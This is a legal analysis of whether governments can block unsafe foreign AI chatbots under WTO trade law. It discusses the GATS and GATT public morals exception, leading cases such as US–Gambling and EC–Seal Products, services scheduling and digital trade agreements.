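# Can States Block Unsafe Foreign AI Services on Public Morals Grounds? The Defence under World Trade Law

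## Trade promises, exceptions and the three leading cases

The public morals exception in world trade law allows a state to break a trade promise when it must do so to protect public morals, meaning the standards of right and wrong conduct that a community or nation maintains. Governments have relied on it to defend bans on internet betting and seal products. A newer question is whether it would also cover a ban on a foreign AI model.

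Suppose a government wants to block a chatbot run from another country, temporarily or permanently, because it believes the chatbot is unsafe. The chatbot might give users working instructions for a poison, or testers might find that it gets around limits set by its developer. But the government has already promised in treaties to let foreign companies sell services to its people, and the chatbot's home government may hold it to that promise. The blocking government would then have to prove that it has a legal justification for the block.

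### The WTO and its tribunals

Most of the world's governments make trade rules and settle disputes about them through the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO began on 1 January 1995 and, as a guide by its Secretariat explains, took over the role that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had filled informally since 1947. GATT still governs trade in goods, while the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), concluded in 1994, covers services. A chatbot used over the internet looks much more like a service than a good, so GATS matters most for AI. GATT matters too, because tribunals read the exceptions in the two treaties together and much of the case law on public morals comes from disputes over goods.

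Only WTO members can bring a case. Most are states, though the European Union and Taiwan also belong. Article XXIII of GATS, in *The General Agreement on Trade in Services and Related Instruments* (1994), lets a member start dispute proceedings if it thinks another member has broken its obligations. Companies cannot do this, so an AI developer that loses a national market must persuade its home government to sue, and that government may not want to disturb its other dealings with the blocking state. A state is responsible under GATS for its ministries, its regional and local authorities, and private bodies that use powers the government has delegated to them. A block ordered by a city or an independent regulator can therefore lead to a dispute against the state.

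Proceedings start with a request for talks. If the talks fail, the complaining government can ask for a panel, the first-instance tribunal, which takes written submissions, holds hearings, finds the facts and applies the law. Either side can then appeal on points of law to a standing tribunal, the Appellate Body. According to IP-Watch's *WTO Appellate Body Report on US China Dispute* (2009), it has seven members and sends its reports for acceptance to the Dispute Settlement Body, in which every WTO member sits. If neither side appeals, the Dispute Settlement Body automatically adopts the panel's report within 60 days (Raja, *WTO rules against EU in dispute with China over fasteners*, 2010). The Appellate Body decided all three of the leading cases on public morals, but it stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, which affects the value of a ruling today.

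These disputes take a long time to resolve. In the one over China's import rules for books and films, the United States asked for talks in April 2007 and the Appellate Body ruled in December 2009.

### Cross-border supply and the three duties

GATS classifies trade in services by who or what crosses the border. In cross-border supply, the service itself moves "from the territory of one Member into the territory of any other Member", as when a chatbot running on servers in one country answers a user in another. GATS also covers three other arrangements, in which the customer travels to the supplier's country, the supplier opens an office or subsidiary in the customer's country, or the supplier's staff travel there to do the work. One AI developer may use several of these at once, selling access to its model from abroad while a local subsidiary serves corporate clients. A state can make different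 promises about each arrangement, so a government that welcomes foreign subsidiaries may have promised nothing about services supplied from abroad, or the reverse.

Three duties could stand in the way of a block.

Under the most-favoured-nation duty, a state must give the services and suppliers of any member treatment "no less favourable" than it gives to like services and suppliers of any other country. This duty applies to services in general, whether or not the state has opened the sector, unless the state listed an exemption. If a government blocks a Chinese chatbot for giving instructions for making explosives but leaves a similar Canadian chatbot with the same fault online, China may have grounds for a complaint.

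Market access is the duty not to cap or exclude suppliers, and it binds a state only in sectors it has opened. Each member's schedule of commitments lists the sectors it opens to foreign suppliers and the terms. In an opened sector, Article XVI prohibits six kinds of limit unless the schedule reserves them, including limits on the number of suppliers and on the total quantity of a service. A state that has promised full access and then licenses only two foreign chatbots has capped the number of suppliers. An outright ban also counts as a cap, set at zero. The WTO's Appellate Body took that view of the American prohibition on remote betting.

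National treatment is the duty not to favour domestic suppliers, and it also depends on the schedule. In a sector it has opened, a state would breach this duty if it made foreign models pass a months-long safety evaluation before release while domestic models only had to file a form. Even a rule worded identically for everyone can be a breach, because the legal test is whether the rule shifts "the conditions of competition" in favour of domestic suppliers. For example, a requirement to run every chatbot on servers inside the country might cost a local firm nothing and a foreign one a great deal. However, a state need not make up for disadvantages that come simply from being foreign, such as a model's poor command of the local language.

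GATT contains similar duties for goods. AlModarra (2017), in *Defining the Contours of the Public Morals Exception under Article XX*, explains that GATT prohibits discrimination among foreign countries and against imports, and that its Article XI adds a general prohibition on import bans and quotas. GATS has no such general rule. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) relied on this contrast in the betting dispute, arguing in its *Summary of the U.S. Second Submission* (2004) that GATS prohibits only certain carefully described limits, and only in sectors where a member has made commitments. A state that has made no commitments in the relevant sector can therefore block every foreign chatbot without needing an exception, provided it treats all foreign countries alike.

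### The wording of the exception

Article XIV of GATS lists the purposes for which a state may depart from its obligations. Paragraph (a) covers measures "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order". Under footnote 5, a state may invoke public order only against "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to "one of the fundamental interests of society". The footnote sets no such threshold for public morals.

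The corresponding paragraph in GATT, Article XX(a), covers measures "necessary to protect public morals" but does not mention public order. The WTO's Appellate Body noted this difference in its betting ruling, but found the two articles similar enough that decisions on one help to interpret the other. The reference to public order in GATS could be useful to a government worried about AI. A model that helps attackers shut down a power grid clearly threatens public order, while its connection to morals takes more explaining.

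Both articles have a similar opening clause, which lawyers call the chapeau. Under the GATS version, a state must not apply its measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries "where like conditions prevail", or use it as a cover for restricting trade in services. The GATT version refers to "the same conditions" and to international trade, but expresses the same idea. Because the clause concerns how a state applies a measure, a ban with a good purpose can still fail if officials enforce it only against foreigners.

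The clause dates from 1946, when governments were drafting a charter for an international trade organization that never came into existence. The WTO's *Article XX General Exceptions*, a chapter of the official index to GATT law, covers the negotiations. One delegation's note warned that states often misused health rules for animals and plants to protect their own producers, and called such indirect protection "an undesirable and dangerous phenomenon". The delegates accepted a general safeguard against abuse, subject to later review of its wording, and placed it before the list of exceptions. Much the same worry applies to AI, because a government with a national AI champion has a commercial reason to find foreign models unsafe.

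### The order of questions and who must prove what

A tribunal takes the issues in a fixed order. The Appellate Body describes the exception itself as calling for a "two-tier analysis": the measure must first fit one of the listed paragraphs, and only then does the tribunal turn to the opening clause. For public morals the first tier contains two separate issues, the aim of the measure and its necessity, which is why AlModarra counts three steps. Put the alleged breach in front and a dispute over an AI block comes down to four questions:

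1. Did the block break a trade promise?
2. Does its aim fall under public morals or public order?
3. Is the block necessary for that aim?
4. Does the state apply it evenly?

The complaining government has to prove the breach. It needs a prima facie case against particular laws or orders, which means enough evidence and argument to succeed unless the other side rebuts it. In the betting dispute, Antigua and Barbuda challenged a "total prohibition" on remote betting that it said American federal and state laws together produced. The WTO's Appellate Body agreed with the panel that this combined effect could not be challenged as a measure in its own right. It allowed the claims against three federal statutes to go ahead but held that the panel should not have examined eight state laws. A government complaining about an AI block would likewise have to identify the statute or regulator's order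 behind it, and could not rely only on showing that the chatbot no longer loads.

From the second question on, the state that imposed the block bears the burden of proof. It must show that its measure addresses public morals or public order. In the betting case, the panel relied on reports and testimony from the US Congress as evidence on this point, so the reasons officials record when they act can matter years later.

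The burden of proving necessity shifts between the parties. The defending state must first offer evidence and argument that its measure is necessary. It does not have to identify every milder measure and explain why each falls short, which the WTO's Appellate Body called an "impracticable and, indeed, often impossible burden". The complaining government must name an alternative, and the defending state must then show why that alternative was not reasonably available. This split helped the United States a good deal. Pauwelyn (2005), in *WTO Softens Earlier Condemnation of U.S. Ban on Internet Gambling*, notes that Antigua failed to put forward any WTO-consistent alternative to an outright ban.

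The defending state must also show that its measure satisfies the opening clause. Fernández, in *WTO's Public Morals Exception*, cites rulings from 2004 to 2017 to support the point that a state must establish both necessity and compliance with this clause. If the state makes a sufficient case that it applies its measure evenly, the complaining government must rebut it with examples of uneven treatment.

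A state must also raise the defence itself, because a panel may not do so for it. The Appellate Body expects a state to do this promptly and clearly, but has been lenient about timing. The United States did not mention Article XIV until its second written submission, in January 2004. The Appellate Body let the defence stand because Antigua had not objected at the time and conceded that it had been able to respond.

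A state can invoke the exception without admitting a breach. A GATT panel said so in 1991, in a dispute over American restrictions on tuna. The GATT members never adopted that report, so its authority is limited. But the United States took this approach in the betting case, arguing that its laws broke no promise and that Article XIV justified them even if they did. A state defending an AI block would almost certainly do the same.

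### Three governments that lost

The betting case was the first dispute about public morals that a tribunal decided, and a later survey, *Lessons from the Case Law on the Public Moral Exception*, covers only eight cases. A tribunal judging an AI block would take most of its reasoning from three of them. The defending government lost overall in each, but never because the tribunal rejected its moral aim.

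*US–Gambling* (2005) is the closest of the three cases to an AI dispute, because foreign companies were supplying a service to people in their homes over the internet. Antigua and Barbuda complained, according to the WTO's appeal report, *United States* (2005), that American laws shut its betting companies out of a market the United States had promised to open. The final ruling concerned three federal statutes, including the Wire Act, which prohibit many kinds of betting across state or national borders. The United States denied making this promise, and its schedule did not mention gambling by name, but the panel and the Appellate Body both read one of its entries as covering betting. The ban therefore breached the American commitment on market access. The United States came close to justifying the ban under the public morals exception. The Appellate Body accepted that the statutes dealt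 with matters of public morals or public order, including money laundering, fraud and betting by minors. It also overturned the panel's finding that the ban was unnecessary, which the panel had based on the American refusal to negotiate with Antigua.

The United States lost on a single point under the opening clause. Another federal law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States had not shown that its ban applied to them as it did to foreign companies. The Appellate Body expressly left open whether the Act really had that effect. Pauwelyn thought the United States could comply simply by clarifying that the Act did not permit remote betting. The US government called the ruling "an important victory", which is largely accurate as a description of the law on necessity.

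*China–Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009) went worse for the defending government. China let only state-owned or state-approved companies import books, newspapers, films, DVDs and sound recordings, and it restricted foreign companies' distribution of some of these products inside the country. USTR's *Measures Affecting Trading Rights and Distribution Services for Certain Publications* sets out the US objection that China had promised on joining the WTO to let all enterprises import. China replied that its importers screened content and so protected public morals. According to CECC's *WTO Rules Against Chinese Trade Restrictions on Books, DVDs, Music, and Films*, a notice from a US government commission on China, China described cultural products as having "a potentially serious negative impact on public morals".

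The panel proceeded on the assumption that such imports could harm Chinese morals, but it did not accept that restricting who may import was necessary to keep harmful content out. AlModarra reports that the Appellate Body confirmed the result. China therefore lost at the necessity step, and the opening clause was never applied. One of China's rules tied the approval of importers to a "State plan", which China had told the panel did not exist in writing. The panel had still accepted that this requirement could help protect morals by keeping the number of importers small. In the appeal report, the WTO's *China* (2009), the Appellate Body reversed the panel on this point because nothing in the record showed that the plan limited the number of importers. Regulators who block an AI model using unpublished criteria would face the same difficulty. Qin (2011), in *Pushing the Limits of Global Governance*,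 argues that the import monopoly gave China's censors great flexibility, and that China would have to restructure its censorship system to comply.

*EC–Seal Products* (2014) concerned a ban on importing and selling seal products in the European Union (formerly the European Communities, hence "EC"). The ban rested on public concern for the welfare of seals. It exempted, among others, products from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities and from hunts to manage marine resources. Canada and Norway complained. According to the WTO's *EC* (2021), an official summary of the dispute, the indigenous exception breached most-favoured-nation treatment because seal products from Greenland had access to the European market that Canadian and Norwegian products did not. The marine management exception breached national treatment, a finding the European Union did not appeal.

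The Appellate Body nonetheless agreed with the panel that the ban was necessary to protect public morals. As in the betting case, the defence failed under the opening clause. The panel had decided that issue by applying a test from a different WTO agreement, on technical standards for goods. The Appellate Body rejected that reasoning but reached the same result after its own analysis, finding that the European Union had not shown that its regime met the clause's requirements, above all in its treatment of indigenous hunts. The European Union therefore lost because of the exceptions it had written into the ban, even though its moral objection to the seal trade had been accepted.

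## When blocking an AI service breaks a trade promise

A government needs the public morals exception only if its block breaks a trade promise, and many blocks do not. Whether a block does so depends mostly on how the AI model reaches its users and on what the government wrote in its schedule of commitments. Governments often wrote these schedules in the 1990s, long before companies sold access to chatbots.

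### How AI crosses a border

The simplest case is a chatbot running on foreign servers, which is cross-border supply under GATS. So is a programming interface (API) that lets a company's own software send requests to a model abroad and receive the answers. API customers are usually businesses, but this makes no difference, because GATS defines a service consumer as "any person that receives or uses a service", and companies count as persons (treaty text reprinted in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, 2025).

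GATT governs a ban on a device with a built-in AI model. A talking toy that runs its model on its own chip, for example, goes through customs like any other toy. GATT generally prohibits import bans, but Pauwelyn, in *Rien ne Va Plus?*, argues that a rule covering both domestic and imported products should breach GATT only if it discriminates against the imports. Separate WTO rules on product standards may also apply. If the toy sends the child's questions to a server abroad, a ban affects both a good and a service, and the state could face claims under both GATT and GATS.

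Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the hardest form to classify. WTO members have argued since the late 1990s, without reaching agreement, about whether something delivered electronically is a good or a service when it could also have been shipped on a disc. The classification matters because GATT's prohibition on import bans applies to goods regardless of what a state has put in its services schedule.

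Open weights can also make it unclear whose service a state is blocking. Under GATS, a service supplied across the border counts as another member's service if it comes from that member's territory. If a Swedish company downloads a Chinese model and runs a chatbot on its own servers in Stockholm, the chatbot looks like a Swedish service. China would have trouble challenging a Swedish block on it, except perhaps by arguing that the block obstructs distribution of the weights.

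### Matching an AI service to a schedule

Most governments based their schedules on W/120, a classification list that the GATT Secretariat circulated on 10 July 1991. It divides services into 11 broad sectors and more than 150 subsectors. Nearly every subsector has a code from the United Nations' provisional Central Product Classification (CPC), a more detailed catalogue with 1,811 subclasses. A tribunal can look up the code in the CPC to find out what a short schedule entry covers.

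The nearest heading for most AI services is "computer and related services", which includes data processing (CPC 843) and databases (CPC 844). Chander, in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, finds that at least 77 countries have made commitments on data processing, though some of these may not cover the whole category. A country with such a commitment runs a greater legal risk in blocking a foreign chatbot than one that made no commitment in the sector.

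However, many AI services could fit several headings, and the WTO's Appellate Body held in the betting case that a service can fall under only one. The sectors in a schedule cannot overlap because a state's duties depend on which sector a service belongs to, so the choice of heading can decide a dispute.

Chander gives the example of a phone app that uses AI to judge whether a mark on the skin is cancerous. The app processes data, but it also provides a medical diagnosis, and human health services have their own code (CPC 931). The catalogue's rules give priority to the more specific description and, failing that, to the one that captures the service's essential character. Both rules would probably place the app under the medical heading. If a country has opened data processing but not health services, Chander thinks it has probably not promised to admit the app.

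A WTO panel reached a similar result by different reasoning in a 2012 dispute over China's rules on card payments. It doubted that anyone could confidently say which of two headings was more specific. Instead, it treated payment processing as one integrated service, made up of parts that companies could also sell separately, and looked for the heading that described the whole.

A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify than the skin app. It drafts contracts, explains symptoms, writes code and keeps lonely people company. No specific heading describes all of this, which favours classifying it as data processing. The blocking government could reply that users are buying advice or entertainment, sectors it never opened. No WTO tribunal has ruled on a chatbot, but the complaining government would have the stronger argument if the whole product were blocked. If the government blocked only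 a medical version, the health heading would be much more plausible.

A trade promise about one service may also protect the AI used to provide it. Under guidelines that WTO members adopted in 2001, opening a sector does not give suppliers a right to sell its inputs separately. But Chander argues that a state that has opened medical diagnosis should not be able to require foreign diagnostic companies to use domestic AI, since such conditions would deprive the promise of its value. On that view, a ban on a foreign model could breach a commitment on health services even if the country has promised nothing on data processing.

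### Old entries and new technology

Under the Appellate Body's reasoning in *China–Publications and Audiovisual Products*, a schedule can cover a service its drafters did not foresee, though some have argued that it cannot. China had made a commitment on the distribution of sound recordings and denied that this included distribution over the internet. As Chander recounts, the Appellate Body found the words of China's schedule "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time". It did not matter whether electronic distribution had been feasible when China joined the WTO. The ruling counts against a similar objection about chatbots, that a government could not have promised to admit them in 1994, when they were not on sale.

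"Data processing" is at least as generic as "distribution". Chander also points out that GATS covers measures affecting trade in services whatever technology the supplier uses, so an insurer that replaces its claims staff with a model is still selling insurance. A tribunal would very probably apply old entries to AI, and the dispute would be about which entry applies.

The US entry in the betting case shows how a tribunal reaches a firm answer from vague words. Sector 10.D of the US schedule contained the phrase "Other recreational services (except sporting)". The United States argued that "sporting" included gambling, so the exception removed betting from its promise. The Appellate Body found that dictionaries allowed both this reading and Antigua's, and it criticised the panel for equating a treaty term's meaning with its dictionary definitions. The rest of the US schedule and other members'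 schedules did not settle the meaning either.

The Appellate Body then examined the negotiating records. W/120 has a subsector 10.D with almost the same wording, "Sporting and other recreational services", which corresponds to CPC group 964. The first branch of that group, sporting services (9641), covers promoting and organising sports events and running sports facilities. The second, other recreational services (9649), covers parks and beaches, gambling and betting (96492), and a subclass for anything left over. By excluding "sporting", the United States had excluded only the first branch.

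The United States argued that CPC codes could not bind it because its schedule did not mention them. But under guidelines from 1993, negotiators were to use W/120 or define their own categories in enough detail "to avoid any ambiguity". Several drafts of the US schedule included a note that its coverage matched W/120 except where otherwise specified. The note was missing from the final version for reasons that remained unclear, but the entry itself had not changed. The Appellate Body concluded that other governments could reasonably have expected the entry to have its usual coverage.

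The last step was to check what the United States had promised for betting supplied from abroad. Its entry in the market access column for cross-border supply was "None", meaning no limits.

Suppose a foreign company had offered Americans an AI bookmaker, a chatbot that discussed the odds and took bets. Under the US schedule as the Appellate Body read it in 2005, the chatbot would have been a betting service despite its use of AI. The United States would therefore have promised it full access, and a total ban would have broken that promise. The classification of an AI companion that people talk to for amusement is less certain. Its home government could argue that it belongs in the residual subclass of recreational services, and the United States could answer that it is data processing or something else.

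### A total ban as a quota of zero

A commitment alone does not prove a breach, because a ban is not obviously one of the six kinds of limit that Article XVI prohibits. Paragraph 2(a) covers limits on the number of suppliers "in the form of numerical quotas", monopolies, exclusive suppliers or an economic needs test, under which a state admits new suppliers only if it thinks the market needs them. Paragraph 2(c) covers limits on the total number of service operations or the total quantity of output. The United States argued that its betting laws contained no numbers or quotas.

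The Appellate Body rejected this. It reasoned that a quota is a maximum and zero is a quantity, so a maximum of zero can count as a numerical quota. It also looked at the terms listed alongside "quotas" in paragraph 2(a), which include monopolies and exclusive suppliers. Elsewhere GATS defines both to include those that a state creates "in effect" as well as formally, which suggests that the drafters did not care much about form. And the 1993 guidelines gave nationality requirements for suppliers as an example of a limit "equivalent to zero quota".

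There was also a practical argument. The drafters had in mind caps above zero because a state that wanted to keep a service out altogether would not have listed it. It would be odd if a state that had listed a service could ban all foreign suppliers but not cap them at five.

For paragraph 2(c), the parties argued about a comma that appears in the French and Spanish texts but not in the English one. The Appellate Body found all three versions grammatically ambiguous and declined to base its decision on the comma. It held that both paragraphs are about quantity, and that banning a service a state has promised to admit reduces the permitted quantity to zero.

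The ruling also covers some partial bans. The Appellate Body upheld the panel's finding that a prohibition on "one, several or all means of delivery" across the border is a zero quota. A government that forced a foreign chatbot out of the app stores but left its website accessible could therefore be in breach if it had promised full access. However, the Appellate Body did not examine this part of the panel's reasoning closely, because the United States had not separately appealed it.

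It is unclear whether Article XVI covers two common kinds of AI block, laws that punish users and orders against a single named model. On the first, the panel thought that prohibitions aimed at gamblers, rather than at companies that offer gambling, fell outside the two paragraphs. The Appellate Body set aside the findings on the state laws concerned for other reasons and did not rule on the point. On the second, the American laws closed off a whole way of supplying betting, whereas an order against one chatbot leaves any number of other foreign developers free to enter the market. The developer's home government can argue that the order sets the permitted quantity of that developer's service at zero. The blocking state can answer that it has not limited the number of suppliers. The complaining government may have a better case under the duties against discrimination.

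### Pauwelyn's objection

Pauwelyn thinks the Appellate Body got the zero quota wrong. In his view, Article XVI deals with how much of a service a country lets in, while rules about quality belong under other articles of GATS. He separates the two by asking whether a supplier can do anything to overcome the restriction. If a country allows only ten new banks, an eleventh can do nothing to get in, but any bank with enough money can meet a minimum capital requirement.

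Pauwelyn gives the example of a driving test for taxi drivers. The test reduces the number of taxis by keeping people who fail it off the road, but nobody would call it a quota. He sees the American betting laws the same way. They required companies to take bets face to face, and their wording applied equally to American and foreign companies. If every rule that excludes someone counts as a zero quota, he argues, Article XVI prohibits most regulation of services and leaves little for the separate article on domestic regulation (Article VI) to cover. States might even have to let foreigners do what they forbid their own companies to do.

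Pauwelyn accepts that a ban on foreigners as such is a true zero quota, because a foreign company cannot stop being foreign. So his argument would not help a state that blocked all foreign chatbots, but it would help one that required every chatbot, domestic or foreign, to pass a model evaluation before release. If a foreign model failed, its developer could fix it and try again, like the taxi driver who failed the test.

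If he is right, such a state would often not need the public morals exception. The complaining government would have to show either discrimination or a breach of Article VI. Where a state has opened a sector, Article VI:5 restricts licensing requirements and technical standards that undermine its commitments. A requirement breaches this rule only if it fails criteria such as being objective, transparent or no more burdensome than necessary to ensure quality, and if it "could not reasonably have been expected" when the state made its commitments. The American betting laws did not meet this second condition for a breach because they were older than the US schedule. AI safety rules are much newer than most commitments, so they would lack that protection and would have to satisfy the criteria.

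Pauwelyn's reading also changes who bears the burden of proof. Under Article XVI, the burden shifts to the blocking state once the complaining government shows that there is a commitment and a ban. Under Article VI, the complaining government would have to prove that the safety test was unnecessarily burdensome. This would give the blocking state a large advantage in a dispute about the inner workings of an AI model, where neither side may have complete evidence.

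A tribunal today would probably still follow the Appellate Body on a flat ban. It would have more freedom in judging a test that models can pass, because the Appellate Body expressly declined to draw a general line between quantitative and qualitative restrictions. Pauwelyn suggests that later rulings could limit the betting decision to prohibitions that block an entire mode of supply. A government that wants to avoid breaching Article XVI should therefore set a standard and block the models that fail it, rather than ban a class of models.

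### Whether an unsafe model is "like" a safe one

The duties against discrimination apply only between "like" services and suppliers. A government that blocks one chatbot and permits another might argue the two are not alike, because one helps users make explosives and the other refuses. If a tribunal agreed, the block would not breach these duties, and the government would not need a defence on that point.

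The leading ruling comes from a tax dispute. Argentina imposed stricter rules on dealings with countries that it classed as not cooperating on tax transparency, and Panama challenged eight of these rules, which covered matters from withholding tax to reinsurance. The panel found that services from the two groups of countries were alike "by reason of origin". The Appellate Body held in the WTO's *Argentina* (2016) that this was an error. A tribunal may presume likeness only where a measure distinguishes between suppliers exclusively by origin. Argentina's list was closely linked to origin, but the panel itself had doubted that origin was the only reason a country was on it.

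A ban on "Chinese chatbots" would very likely trigger the presumption, but a ban on chatbots that fail a published test would not. Some rules fall in between because they depend on the developer's home country, but for a reason, such as a rule admitting models only from countries whose governments inspect AI developers. Such a rule resembles Argentina's list, and a tribunal would have to compare the services properly.

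In that comparison, the tribunal decides whether the services compete with each other. It looks at the characteristics of the services and their suppliers, what customers use and prefer, and how catalogues such as the CPC classify the services. Differences in regulation count only if they affect how the services compete. Argentina had offered evidence that access to tax information affected consumers' preferences, and the Appellate Body faulted the panel for failing to assess it.

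Safety can matter here, as it did in an earlier case about asbestos, where the Appellate Body treated the fibres' link to cancer as relevant to both their physical properties and buyers' behaviour. A state that blocks an AI service could present similar evidence, for example that hospitals and banks refused to buy a model after it failed a safety evaluation.

But the comparison with asbestos works poorly for many AI risks. Builders avoid asbestos partly because they may have to pay for the harm. When a chatbot explains how to make a poison, the victim is usually someone other than the customer, and a customer who wants the recipe will prefer the unsafe model. Buyers also won't avoid a model because of misalignment they don't know about. If people switch freely between two chatbots for the same tasks, a tribunal would probably find the chatbots alike even if one is much more dangerous.

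The state's motives do not count at the next step, when a panel decides whether the treatment is "less favourable". In the Argentine dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body held that treatment is less favourable if a measure worsens competitive conditions for like foreign services, whatever the reason for it. It disagreed with the panel, which had been willing to consider regulatory concerns at this step. Those concerns belong under the exceptions, so a state that blocks a dangerous foreign model while leaving a competing one online should expect to defend the block under Article XIV.

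A state has a better chance at this stage if it blocks every model with the same fault. A foreign developer that loses access would then struggle to show that the rule favours domestic or other foreign suppliers.

### Blocks that need no excuse

A state needs no defence for blocking an AI service in a sector it has not opened, provided the block treats all foreign countries alike. Exemptions from this condition, known as most-favoured-nation treatment, are no longer easy to get. Members could list them when GATS took effect, and more than 90 still maintain some, according to a WTO overview that Weiler and colleagues reproduce. In principle, these exemptions were to last no more than ten years, and they date from long before the present disputes over AI.

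A state can withdraw a promise under Article XXI once the promise has been in force for three years. It must give at least three months' notice and negotiate compensation with any affected member that asks. The United States began this procedure for betting services after it lost to Antigua. A government that expects to keep foreign chatbots out permanently might prefer to change its schedule and compensate affected members once rather than defend the ban indefinitely.

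Governments also have wide freedom over the AI they use themselves. Under Article XIII, none of the three duties applies to rules on what government agencies buy, as long as the services are for governmental purposes and not for commercial resale or for use in services sold commercially. A ministry may therefore choose a domestic model for its staff, or refuse every model from one country, without breaching those duties. Some WTO members, including the European Union, have joined a separate agreement on government procurement, which imposes its own duties.

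In a recent example from Sweden, a ban on government employees using the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude took effect on 26 October 2026 because of security concerns about data processing, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026). InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026) adds that the ban covers work computers at the Government Offices, which had already blocked the Chinese model DeepSeek. Staff may use Microsoft's Copilot, and some can still reach ChatGPT and Claude through an internal platform. The office's head of digitalisation said using AI from developers without a formal agreement with the office could harm information security.

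This is a government deciding which suppliers it will deal with, and the public can still use both chatbots. Article XIII does not fit perfectly, since it refers to services that agencies purchase, and an employee may open a chatbot in a browser for free. But a complaint would face other obstacles, because the ban does not limit who may sell to the Swedish public, and both the permitted and the blocked products include models from American companies. If Sweden extended the ban to private companies or the general public, Article XIII would no longer cover it, and the Swedish and EU commitments on computer services would matter.

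### Digital trade agreements

Some governments have made further promises to each other outside the WTO. Article V of GATS allows groups of members to open their services markets more widely among themselves if their agreement covers a substantial range of sectors and removes most discrimination within them. A block that is lawful under GATS can still breach one of these agreements.

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) includes Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom among its members. Its services chapter reverses the GATS method, so that a service is open unless a government has listed a reservation. A new kind of AI service is therefore open by default, and the argument about 1991 headings is mostly irrelevant. A separate chapter on electronic commerce prohibits discrimination against "digital products", which include computer programs,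 and requires governments to allow businesses to transfer data across borders. A downloadable model fits the definition of a digital product better than it fits either GATT or GATS. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) has similar rules. Both agreements also have clauses on source code, which affect what a regulator can demand to see.

A government that breaches these extra duties can still use the public morals exception. For digital trade, both the CPTPP and the USMCA incorporate paragraph (a) of GATS Article XIV, so a defence that works at the WTO should largely work under these agreements too.

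The WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce would add much less. The text published in July 2024 covers matters such as electronic signatures, online consumer protection and customs duties on electronic transmissions. It omits binding rules on data flows and source code, because the negotiators could not agree on them, and it incorporates the general exceptions of both GATT and GATS. The agreement can become part of the WTO's rules only if every member consents. Its supporters sought that consent over the winter of 2024–25 and failed, with India among the objectors. Without that consent, a government cannot ask a WTO panel to enforce the agreement. Even if every member consented, blocking a chatbot would breach little in the text.

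## Whether AI safety counts as public morals or public order

Once the complaining government has proved a breach, the blocking state must show that its block serves public morals or public order. No defending government lost at this step in the three leading cases, but in January 2026 a panel rejected a public morals defence at this point in a dispute over American tax credits for clean energy. A government that wants to argue that an AI risk is a moral problem now has to address that ruling.

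The usual definition of public morals comes from the panel in the betting dispute, which defined them as standards of right and wrong conduct maintained by a community or on its behalf. The panel took public order to mean "the preservation of the fundamental interests of a society", as public policy and law reflect them. It added that morals vary with time and place, and that states should have some scope to define them according to their own values. The WTO's Appellate Body upheld the panel's conclusion and left both definitions in place.

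*Trade and Morality* (Marwell 2006) explains how the panel applied them. The panel first considered whether gambling in general is a moral matter, relying mostly on what other countries did. Five of them, including Norway and Uruguay, had prohibited or severely restricted internet gambling. The panel also cited European court rulings that upheld national limits on gambling, and a 1927 League of Nations debate about whether a moral exception would let a state ban imported lottery tickets. It then turned to the congressional record and concluded that Congress had designed the American statutes to deal with problems such as fraud, money laundering and underage gambling.

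The panel found that the statutes protected public morals "and/or" public order, without sorting the problems into one category or the other. Antigua objected that the panel had never decided whether the threat was "genuine and sufficiently serious", as footnote 5 requires for public order. The Appellate Body replied that the panel had included this threshold in its definition of public order and did not have to make a separate finding. A state defending an AI block can therefore plead both grounds together, and the tribunal may never make it choose. The state would still be wise to offer evidence of a serious threat, because the seriousness of many AI risks is more disputed than that of fraud and money laundering.

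### What a state need not prove about its morals

In the seal dispute, Canada pointed out that Europeans tolerate some animal suffering in slaughterhouses and deer hunts. It argued that the panel should have worked out the exact European standard of animal welfare and then checked whether seal hunts fell below it. Canada said that if seal hunts were no crueller than deer hunts, they posed no risk to European morals.

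In *European Communities* (2014, paragraphs 5.198 to 5.200), the WTO Appellate Body held that a state need not prove a risk to its morals, because the scientific methods used to assess dangers to health are of little help with moral questions. It also held that a panel need not identify the exact content of the moral standard, and that a state may choose different levels of protection for similar moral concerns. The European Union could therefore ban seal products and still allow deer hunting.

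Suppose a government blocks a chatbot that makes sexual images of real people. Under these rulings, it would not have to show that the images corrupt anyone or specify exactly which images offend its public. At this step, it could also leave ordinary photo-editing software on sale without weakening its defence.

The rulings give governments a reason to describe physical dangers as moral ones. Both treaties have a separate exception for protecting life and health, and the Appellate Body accepted that that exception may require a particular focus on danger or risk. A government with weak evidence that a chatbot helps poisoners might prefer to say that the chatbot offends public morals. Marwell gives tribunals a reason to resist this, which is that the exceptions for health and national security would be redundant if public morals covered those subjects too.

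### Whether the state designed the measure for that aim

A state may sincerely hold a moral standard, but its defence can still fail if the measure has little to do with that standard. Tribunals therefore also ask whether the state designed the measure to protect public morals, and they have disagreed about how demanding this test is.

The disagreement goes back to *Colombia–Textiles*, a dispute over Colombian tariffs on clothing and footwear that were heaviest on goods with low declared prices. Colombia said criminals were laundering money by importing goods at artificially low prices. According to *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), Colombia wanted the panel to accept its description of the aim largely at face value. The panel refused, noting that the decree did not mention money laundering and that Colombia's supporting statements all dated from after the dispute began. It concluded that Colombia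 had not designed the tariff to fight money laundering.

The Appellate Body reversed that conclusion in 2016. It held that a measure passes this step if it is "not incapable" of protecting public morals, and that the panel should have then examined necessity. Colombia's tariff passed because it could discourage some of the suspicious imports. Colombia still lost because it had not shown how much the tariff contributed to fighting money laundering.

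In *Brazil–Taxation* (2017), Brazil gave tax relief to companies that made digital television equipment in the country, and said this would help close the gap in access to information technology. This panel, too, readily accepted that social inclusion was a moral concern in Brazil and that the programme was related to it. Brazil lost because the panel did not find the tax relief necessary, since Brazil could have widened access without favouring local factories. The case still shows that public morals extend well beyond traditional vices such as gambling and pornography.

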